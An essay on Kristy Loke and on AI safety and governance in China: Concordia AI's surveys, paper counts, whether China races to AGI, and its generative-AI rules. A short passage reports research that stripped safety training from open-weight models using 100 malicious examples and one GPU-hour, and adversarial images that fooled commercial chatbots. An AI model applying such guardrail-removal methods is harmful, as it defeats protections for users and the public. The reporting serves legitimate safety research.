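# Kristy Loke on AI Safety and AI Governance in China

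## Kristy Loke's career and the Concordia AI report on AI safety in China

Kristy Loke researches how China develops and governs artificial intelligence (AI). Loke has a bachelor's degree in philosophy, politics and economics from the University of Warwick and a master's in international and public affairs from the University of Hong Kong, and worked in Hong Kong as a corporate risk and finance analyst covering Chinese technology companies. In 2023, Loke was a winter fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, also lists Loke as affiliated with The Future Society, an AI governance organisation in Paris, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Loke is now a research fellow at MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme for AI safety researchers.

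Loke has published little, and much of it is joint work. With Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, Loke wrote a report on AI topics that the United States and China could usefully discuss. With Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Loke argued against the idea that the two countries are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Both pieces rely on facts about what Chinese scientists, officials and companies do about the dangers of AI. Concordia AI's series of reports, *State of AI Safety in China*, is a main English-language source for those facts.

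It is unclear what Loke contributed to the first edition, published in October 2023. Loke's website lists the affiliation with Concordia AI but does not mention a role in the report. The second edition, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), is by Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, who thank unnamed affiliates for reviewing drafts and helping to assemble a database of papers. Loke may have been one of these affiliates but is not credited by name. The findings are Concordia AI's rather than Loke's own.

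### What Concordia AI set out to map

Concordia AI released the first edition on 23 October 2023, nine days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Tse, the chief executive, shared it with others at the summit. The authors thought foreigners had a poor grasp of what people in China were thinking and doing about AI safety, and they knew of no earlier attempt at a full survey. They covered domestic governance, international governance, technical safety research, expert opinion, company practice and public opinion in about 160 pages.

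Ng argued in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2024) that China does far more about AI safety than many Western observers assume, and that this makes international coordination "more feasible than many may think". This is advocacy as well as description, and it comes from an organisation that lists international cooperation among its areas of work. Concordia AI has also taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It discloses this and states that none of those contracts related to the 2024 report.

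The survey covers frontier AI, a term the summit's hosts had popularized. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023) applies it to general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. Concordia AI added narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering, and left out autonomous weapons. Much of the debate concerns misuse, the risk that people use AI to do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. A separate worry is loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts in ways people can no longer correct or stop.

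The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", including public order. Concordia AI writes "safety/security" where the sense is ambiguous, and it excludes matters such as data security and the physical protection of AI facilities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, cites contacts close to the regulators who said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) judges the state's conception more harshly, calling key parts of it "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A Chinese policy document that calls for AI *anquan* is therefore weak evidence of concern about frontier risks unless it names those risks.

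### Government action at home and abroad

Concordia AI concluded in 2023 that the Chinese government had built powerful tools for governing AI domestically but was using them for purposes other than frontier risks. Regulators already ran an algorithm registry and security reviews, and an ethics review system for research was being developed. All of these could be applied to frontier risks. Little had changed by the following spring. A new technical standard for generative AI mentioned deception, self-replication and help with weapons as long-term risks but contained no concrete measures against them.

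The Communist Party's leadership sent a stronger signal in July 2024, when its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic priorities roughly every five years, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Concordia AI pointed out in its review of the year, *AI Safety in China* (2025), that the official English translation used "safety" where some earlier documents had used "security". The wording is suggestive, but the plenum did not specify what the oversight would consist of.

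China acted earlier in diplomacy. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to stay under human control and for countries to work together to stop terrorists from misusing it. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement on frontier AI. Concordia AI cautioned that the choice of venue would matter, because Beijing prefers to hold such talks under the United Nations. The authors found that only two of eight unofficial or semi-official AI dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 dealt mainly with frontier safety.

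### Technical safety research

Because Concordia AI counts papers, technical research is the easiest part of AI safety in China to follow over time. For the Spring 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 onward to which Chinese researchers had contributed substantially. It included only work on large models or on AI models for science, which excluded much of the safety research on smaller models. It then looked at the last two or three authors listed on each paper, who are usually the senior researchers who guided the work. A research group counted as "key" if at least one of its members was listed in that position on three or more of the papers.

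Counted this way, Chinese institutions produced nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in the six months before the Spring 2024 edition, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. That edition identified 11 key groups. The October 2023 edition listed 13, but under a much looser rule.

The current figures come from the 2026 edition, which Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad announced on 14 July 2026 in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the count for April 2026 as 57 papers, up from around 36 in June 2025. There are now 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

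| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 7 | 13 (October, looser rule) |
| Six months to May 2024 | nearly 15 | 11 |
| 2024 as a whole | 18 | 24 (December) |
| June 2025 | about 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The roughly eightfold rise since 2023 is probably real, but the last two rows are single months and the others are averages. The number of key groups more than doubled between May and December 2024 while monthly output held steady, which Concordia AI took as a sign that more researchers were focusing mainly on safety. That may be right, but a threshold of three papers also becomes easier to reach as the database covers more time, if Concordia AI counted papers across the whole period. After 2024, monthly output tripled while the list of groups hardly grew. Either the established groups became much more productive, or many newcomers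 write a paper or two and never reach the threshold, or Concordia AI tightened its rule again. The counts also don't show whether safety work grew faster than Chinese AI research in general.

In 2023 researchers put most of their effort into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and testing robustness, meaning how well a model withstands attack. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter issue from that autumn, describes typical examples. In one, a team under Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University made images that fooled models whose inner workings it could inspect, then tried the same images on commercial chatbots. The images fooled Google's Bard 22% of the time, Bing Chat 26%, GPT-4V 45%, and ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, 86%.

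Another team, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Using 100 malicious examples and one hour on a single graphics chip, the researchers trained the safeguards out of several such models, including Meta's Llama 2 and the Chinese models InternLM and Baichuan 2. The altered models produced harmful content on request and remained about as useful as before for other tasks. This result is awkward for China because Chinese developers release many of their best models as open-weight models.

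By the spring of 2024, the range of research had widened. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong wrote about aligning AI with society as well as with individual users. ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Fudan's language-processing group both worked on unlearning, which aims to remove unwanted knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a test for the misuse of AI in chemistry. Tianjin University's OpenEval included checks for power-seeking and self-awareness. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench included questions about biological and chemical harm, malware and critical infrastructure, while its FLAMES benchmark tested models on Chinese values such as harmony as well as on harmlessness. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, lagged, partly because much of that work used models too small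 to count, but it gained ground later in the year.

It is debatable which groups count as Chinese. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, and Concordia AI noted that the relevant ByteDance researchers were in the United States. The quality of the groups' work is even harder to judge. Eight of the 11 groups in 2024 had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who ranked in the top 2% of scientists in their field by citations. Concordia AI inferred that the safety work was probably good too, but acknowledged that such measures are incomplete and lag behind events. Past honours are only a rough guide to the quality of new papers on a different subject, and Concordia AI advised readers to look at the papers themselves.

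Ding, who would later write with Loke, told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, that the momentum came from labs and researchers as well as from policy, and especially from Peking and Tsinghua universities. According to EconoTimes, the writer Nick Corvino argued in October 2026 that safety researchers in China who work independently of such institutions have "basically no money", because philanthropy is scarce and there are few full-time posts. There are no published figures to check his claim against.

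### Which scientists warn of extreme risks

A few Chinese experts voiced worries about advanced AI as early as 2016. Concordia AI dates the wider discussion to the release of GPT-3 in 2020. It found that by 2023 frontier risk had become a common topic at China's leading AI conferences. Several Chinese scientists signed that year's international open letters.

The most explicit warnings come from a few senior people. One is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In October 2023, he and his Tsinghua colleague Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, convened a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in England with two Western researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The scientists said in a joint statement that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Yao and Zhang also signed an article that month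 on managing AI risks, as did Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law. The signatories warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems, and they asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Some of them have official roles: Xue and Gao sit on an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology.

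Participants in the same dialogue met again in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five "red lines" for AI systems: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception. The signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, who signed in a personal capacity. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote in newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's publicity department that AGI could lead to human extinction.

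Concordia AI itself called the circle behind the red lines "small but influential", which seems about right. Its review of 2024 focused on experts who had expressed concern, and acknowledged that others disagree. Its reports can therefore establish that the concern exists at a high level, but not how common it is in China. Conference programmes offer a crude check. At the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 15 of 107 forums dealt with safety or governance, up from 10 of 133 a year earlier. At the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology gathering in Beijing, none of the seven AI forums did.

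Institutions closer to the government are less alarmed than Yao or Gao Wen. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, accepts that AGI could escape control but gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it thinks the danger is unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI summarises the study in *AI Safety in China #24*). Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful and governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

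Official language has nonetheless shifted towards the scientists' concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. It cited as important evidence the February 2025 launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology. This concern does not imply support for slowing down. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in the same month Xi said AI must stay under human control, and the foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering".

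There is little evidence of what the general public thinks. In a March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and the pollsters did not define "loss of control."

### Company practice

Companies have moved more slowly than the scientists. In 2023 Concordia AI described the companies' approach to frontier risks as passive. They published general ethics principles, and the tests they disclosed mostly concerned truthfulness and toxic content. The next edition of Concordia AI's report found much the same. DeepSeek's technical paper for its V2 model, for example, named alignment with human values as the ultimate goal but reported no safety benchmark results. Ant Group, a financial technology company, claimed that nearly 20% of its large-model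 technical staff worked on ethics, but nobody outside the company could verify this.

Zhipu joined an international set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set that December. According to AI Frontiers' 2025 article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy, and DeepSeek had not joined a second domestic round. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, Graylin and colleagues found that frontier labs generally treated safety as compliance with government rules and largely left loss of control out of their priorities. The labs described AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", a more practical notion than the one common in American debates.

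SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, made the broadest count, covering 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models (3.6%), and only nine of those had the result available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run tests without publishing them. The count also includes years when models were far weaker, so it probably understates current practice for the most capable models.

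There are signs of change there. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of the model GLM-5.3. DeepSeek, which had published no safety benchmark for V2, commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate a much later model, resulting in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, DeepSeek had no say over the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are decent terms, but Concordia AI, on which foreign readers rely for much of their understanding of Chinese AI safety, now takes payment from one of the companies it covers.

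## The argument that China is not racing to AGI

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), an essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that China's government mainly wants to put AI to use, and that the race to AGI is between American companies. They accept that the United States and China compete in AI, but reject the claim that the two countries are racing to reach AGI first. American technology executives and officials have often described AI as such a race since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, one in which the winner gains an advantage that the loser may never make up.

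### The essay's argument

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near and see today's methods as a promising step that will probably fall short of it. This is the least documented part of the argument, because the essay names none of these advisers. It is consistent, however, with the view of the industry ministry's think tank that an AI is unlikely to escape control in the near term.

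The authors then turn to China's top leaders, who had not made AGI a national priority or target. The authors were unsure whether these leaders even wanted AGI in the American sense. The leaders clearly wanted growth that depends less on cheap exports, and they saw AI adoption as a way to get it. The government therefore worked to supply companies of all sizes with computing power and data. In 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 came close to the best Western models. Beijing responded by pushing adoption harder through the AI+ Initiative, a programme for spreading AI through the economy. This is good evidence for the essay's thesis, because the new models gave Beijing an obvious opportunity to concentrate its resources on the leading labs. The authors saw no sign of a major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project.

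They also point to market reforms, including an April 2025 law that promised private companies stronger protection. They write that if the reforms succeed, China will have moved away from state-centred innovation. This part of the case is weaker, because private companies are running the American race to AGI, and freer private companies in China could race too.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that American AI companies gain from the story of a race. The companies cite the danger of Chinese AGI when they ask for new energy infrastructure, the removal of state regulations and access to copyrighted data, and when they lobby against stronger oversight. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives detailed examples, but it is not independent support, since its author wrote the underlying paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. In 2017, for instance, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned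 American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions from the government to compete. One of the officials came to see this as a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a Californian bill on safety testing, with a warning that the bill would let China take the lead.

But the companies' interests conflict. Anthropic has used the Chinese threat to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology widely. American motives also can't tell us China's intentions, because lobbyists can exploit the threat whether or not it is real.

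### Loke on the April 2025 Politburo session

Loke had made part of this case alone a few months earlier. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions an expert briefs the leaders and Xi Jinping signals his priorities. Loke was one of the specialists who interpreted the official summary of the session in DigiChina's *Forum*.

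Loke saw in it a renewed commitment to the "new whole-of-nation" approach. Under this approach, Loke explains, the government gives strong organisational and financial support but accepts that the market is better at producing breakthroughs in core technology. Loke concluded that DeepSeek's success had not changed the strategy. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reads the same Chinese phrase differently. He takes it to mean that the party mobilises state institutions, elite labs and companies to work together.

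Loke also linked the session's emphasis on applications to the Four Orientations, guidelines for science and technology that Xi introduced in 2020. In Loke's reading, they mean that economic transformation and value creation should guide research priorities, and China therefore sees its competition with the United States as one it can win through adoption, "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence". Loke argued that this explains why Beijing had not put key resources behind "handpicked AGI champions". The guidelines are broader than this reading suggests, since they direct scientists towards the world's scientific frontier as well as the economy, the country's major needs and people's health.

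Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), supports Loke's view on adoption. Xi wanted AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications" and companies to lead the innovation system. But he also spoke of winning superiority in AI and called for breakthroughs in basic theory and a concentrated effort on advanced chips and foundational software. Loke infers that China expects to beat the United States through adoption, but this is debatable. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the same forum, took Xi's words to mean "game on for AI supremacy".

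The summary does not mention AGI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University noticed that it does not mention large language models either, and that the expert who briefed the leaders, Zheng Nanning, comes from the older field of computer vision. Beijing was already regulating generative AI in some detail by then. Since the summary left that out too, the absence of AGI is weak evidence that the leaders were uninterested in it.

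How Chinese leaders have treated earlier technologies is better evidence. Loke discussed the roots of their lack of interest in AGI in a 2025 interview with the journalist Vanessa Bates Ramirez, and describes their excitement about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, as long-held. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly told Transformer that the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The AI+ Initiative resembles Internet+, a 2015 programme for bringing the internet into different industries. In People's Daily, the party's newspaper, China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Such technologies enrich countries by spreading, and inventing them first matters less.

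### What China's leaders say

The claim that China is racing to AGI could mean that its leaders have made AGI a goal, that its companies are pursuing it, or that the state is committing money and chips to it. The newsletter ChinaTalk, which staged a debate on the question in early 2025, criticised the question for treating China as a single actor. Founders may hope to build AGI while officials look for practical gains.

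China's leaders have used the usual Chinese term for AGI at least once. In spring 2023 the Politburo stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can also mean "general-purpose AI", a description that already fitted ChatGPT. A couple of months later an article in People's Daily referred to the meeting and explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. Whatever the Politburo meant, the bureaucracy did not take it as an order to build superhuman AI. The industry ministry then made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

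Johnson (2025) makes the strongest contrary case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He traces AGI's spread from local projects to national modernisation plans. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city published measures in 2023 that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that named embodied and brain-inspired intelligence among its subfields. Johnson argues that the industry ministry and the State Council, China's cabinet, took up the goal that summer and tied it to milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

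His local evidence is solid and shows that Chinese local governments fund research they call AGI, which the Wire China essay leaves out. The national evidence is much thinner. The ministry's phrase, "general large models", is an ordinary way to describe the systems behind chatbots, and the ministry paired it with models for particular industries. The State Council's August 2025 document on AI+ doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its numerical targets are for adoption, with intelligent devices and AI agents to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Johnson calls this "applied AGI", but that definition is so loose that almost any ambitious AI policy would count.

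He is more persuasive when he argues that adoption and frontier research support each other. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, and research gives China control over the technology. If that is right, Loke contrasts the two too sharply, and evidence that Beijing wants adoption cannot show that it doesn't want AGI.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute took a middle position in DigiChina's forum. Costigan started from Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in science, a phrase that People's Daily had used for everything from redefining the boundaries of human wisdom to upgrading traditional industries. Costigan concluded that policymakers appear "tacitly supportive" of AGI, so long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. The evidence is only word choice, but the conclusion is plausible. It is also compatible with most of Loke's argument, since a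 government can welcome AGI without racing to build it.

Official language has since moved a little towards Costigan's reading. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer treats the wording as cautious, which is fair, since exploring paths is far short of setting a target. Still, the wording makes it harder to argue that China's leaders have no interest in AGI. High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), published a few weeks before the plan, distinguished technology leaders who talk openly about AGI from policymakers who don't seem focused on a race.

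A national plan that defined AGI and set a date for it would largely settle what the leaders want. Without one, the best evidence will come from how ministries interpret the new line in their calls for research funding, which is how the meaning of the 2023 phrase became clearer.

### What Chinese companies pursue

The essay's title contrasts China with American companies, which leaves out the Chinese companies that say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, described AGI as a certainty and artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

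Liang remains committed to AGI. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that he had repeatedly told investors about this goal in May 2026. At a private meeting in July, he put progress towards AGI ahead of maximising profit, according to *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (China Money Network, 2026).

But Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, calls Liang and Wu exceptions and argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products. Liang and Wu are odd exceptions, since they lead DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers, and the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have voiced similar ambitions.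 However, founders use such talk to attract money and staff, and anyone who discounts Altman's statements for that reason should also discount Liang's.

Some of the disagreement is about what Chinese companies mean by AGI. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society and his colleagues report that the labs he met at the 2026 Shanghai conference see AGI as one long-term goal among several. Those labs' standard for AGI, "smart enough to do human work", is more ambitious than it sounds. It is close to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's definition, AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI has also long defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Wu also described AGI ambitiously in early 2025, saying that it would be able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities and, because wages make up half of global GDP, would create the world's largest industry.

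Chinese labs differ from their American rivals more in what they expect to happen after AGI than in whether they want it. Being a few months late is a disaster if whoever builds AGI first gains lasting dominance, but if AGI is one stage in a long process of automating work, a company can follow closely and charge less. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that he does not see the American "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. Chinese companies want AGI, but most do not talk as though everything depends on getting there first, and this seems to be the most defensible sense in which they are not racing.

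Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute for AGI, doubts that ever larger language models will get there. Like Andrew Yao, he thinks a true AGI must be embodied, meaning able to act in the physical world. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring embodied approaches. Someone who looked only for giant data centres would miss this work, and it is much harder to tell from outside how fast it is progressing.

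How much the companies spend on pursuing AGI is still unclear. DeepSeek and Moonshot are both considering stock market listings in early 2027, and their prospectuses should show more clearly how much they spend on research and how much on serving customers.

### Where state money and chips go

Loke's spring 2025 remark about champions fitted the evidence at the time. DeepSeek had no outside investors and relied on money from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The Chinese government's earlier AI "megaproject" had spread about $300 million over dozens of small research projects. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. ChinaTalk pointed out that this was to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as chips and algorithms. Stargate, the data centre venture led by OpenAI, was meant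 to spend $100 billion a year on computing power alone.

The situation changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek took its first outside funding, about 50 billion yuan (more than $7 billion). After the Shanghai conference in July, Graylin wrote, in a collection that also includes a piece by Loke, that the company was now partly state-owned. He attributed its valuation to its status as a national champion and to the expectation that the state would underwrite its success. By October DeepSeek was raising money again and favouring government and corporate funds over private funds that pool individuals' money. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that the round was nearly $16 billion and that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

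The claim that Beijing backs no champions is therefore out of date, at least for DeepSeek. It is less clear that the state handpicked the company, since it invested after DeepSeek had become famous with private funding. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported that Liang put in a controlling share of the June round, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top outside backers. State-led funds had also invested in Zhipu in March 2025. Graylin found that central and local governments were seeking stakes in AI start-ups, and that companies with plans abroad often resisted because state ownership can hurt them there. The state seems to be buying into several likely winners, which is a real change from 2025 but still well short of a Manhattan Project.

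The sums are also small by American standards. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, about 40 times DeepSeek's whole funding round.

Low spending and small clusters might reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the best. Chinese labs still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. So the absence of giant clusters inside China is weaker evidence that the country is not racing to AGI than the Wire China essay suggests.

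Two facts count against the idea that Beijing is racing to build AGI. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but operators spread them across small data centres and left many underused. And after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers, as Chan recounts in the Brookings article. A government that thought AGI was a few years away would probably have taken every chip it could get, while one that expected a long contest might refuse them to build up its own suppliers. Beijing's choice is strong evidence against a sprint, but it is compatible with a slower and very determined pursuit.

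The 2026 five-year plan fits this reading. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds that it aims to get more out of existing hardware through national infrastructure planning, local government oversight and wider use of cloud services. None of these measures requires Beijing to gather its chips in one place for a single lab.

How China distributes its own advanced chips will be the clearest test of whether it is racing to AGI. Triolo expects the chipmaker SMIC to expand production in Shanghai and the government to help allocate the new capacity. It would be strong evidence of a state-backed race if one or two labs received most of that capacity for training, whereas Loke's account would look right if it went mainly to cloud providers, telecoms companies and manufacturers. The terms of the state's investment in DeepSeek also matter, especially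 whether the state guaranteed the company access to chips or gained a say over what it builds.

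## How China regulates AI and why it favours openness

Beijing already has a large say over every Chinese AI company as a regulator, whatever influence it gains over DeepSeek as an investor. Loke's second main position is that Beijing has used this power with some restraint. In an August 2026 essay for the Asia Society, part of the collection on the Shanghai conference by Graylin and colleagues, Loke argues that Beijing has pursued governance and development together since 2023, making rules early but keeping them narrow enough for the industry to grow. Loke complains that analysts often portray Chinese leaders and regulators as "reckless, anxious, or rigid".

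### The Interim Measures

Loke's main example is the Interim Measures, China's rules for chatbots, image generators and similar services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final text followed in July and took effect on 15 August. According to *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, these were the world's first binding rules written specifically for generative AI.

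The Measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains that research is exempt, and so are tools that an organisation or industry develops for its own use. A lab can therefore train a model, and a bank can run one internally, without falling under the Measures.

Before that point the provider must have obtained its training data legally and must take responsibility for any personal information in it. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also register its algorithm. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes registration as the most important enforcement tool, because the provider has to file documents showing how it complies with each requirement.

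After release, the provider must label AI-generated content and keep banned material out of the service's answers. The list of banned material is long and political. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* quotes bans on content that "incites subversion of state power", damages the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability. In practice, developers have to filter both what goes into a model and what comes out.

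The regulator softened the rules considerably between April and July:

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house tools | Covered | Exempt |
| Newly outlawed content | Provider must fine-tune the model within three months | No deadline, and other fixes allowed |
| False information | "Prevent" it | Increase transparency and reduce harmful falsehoods |
| Drafting bodies | Internet regulator alone | Joined by the economic planning commission, the science ministry and others |

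The three-month deadline would have hurt developers of open-source models most, since they would have had to keep retraining old versions. The China Project thought it might have led to a shortage of such models. The new drafting bodies mattered too, because one of them, the science ministry, could counterbalance an internet regulator whose job is security and control of information. The final text also introduced the idea of grading AI systems by risk, so that officials could concentrate on the dangerous ones.

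These revisions are good evidence for Loke's view. Beijing listened to companies and removed demands that no developer could have met, such as that a chatbot never produce falsehoods. It relaxed the requirements that cost companies money but kept the political ones. The China Project broadly praised the revisions but still thought the main purpose was to assert control.

The State Council told regulators to identify emerging risks, keep prohibitions narrow and avoid deterring good-faith innovation. Loke also points to DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which Chinese labs produced under this regime. These models show that the rules did not cripple the industry. They are weaker evidence of how skilfully Beijing balanced risk and innovation, because the Measures barely touch the research that produces such models. Developers who spoke to Graylin in Shanghai found the existing constraints burdensome.

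### The AI Law that has not arrived

DigiChina recounts that the State Council announced a few months after ChatGPT's release that it would work towards a comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Law. In its legislative plan for 2024, the Council promised to submit a draft that year to the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared.

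Scholars have written their own draft AI laws. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a dedicated AI regulator and a "negative list" of risky activities that would need a licence, while everything else would need only registration. A rival draft from the China University of Political Science and Law would supervise advanced systems more closely. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the Academy's draft is independent research that neither the legislature nor the State Council commissioned. Foreign readers sometimes mistake it for a preview of the law.

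The delay is consistent with Loke's view that the government prefers narrow rules it can revise quickly. Disagreement among ministries over who should be in charge would explain it equally well, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, China has detailed rules for AI services and their content, but far fewer for the underlying models.

### Loke's essay on openness

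Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, his first in the event's nine years. The day before, the Beijing company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Within a day, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for web coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

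Loke considers the speech Xi's clearest answer so far to the question of what China wants from AI. Xi organised it around four points:

- deepening openness and development that benefits everyone
- improving awareness of risks and keeping AI safe and controllable
- encouraging cultural diversity
- building global governance by consensus

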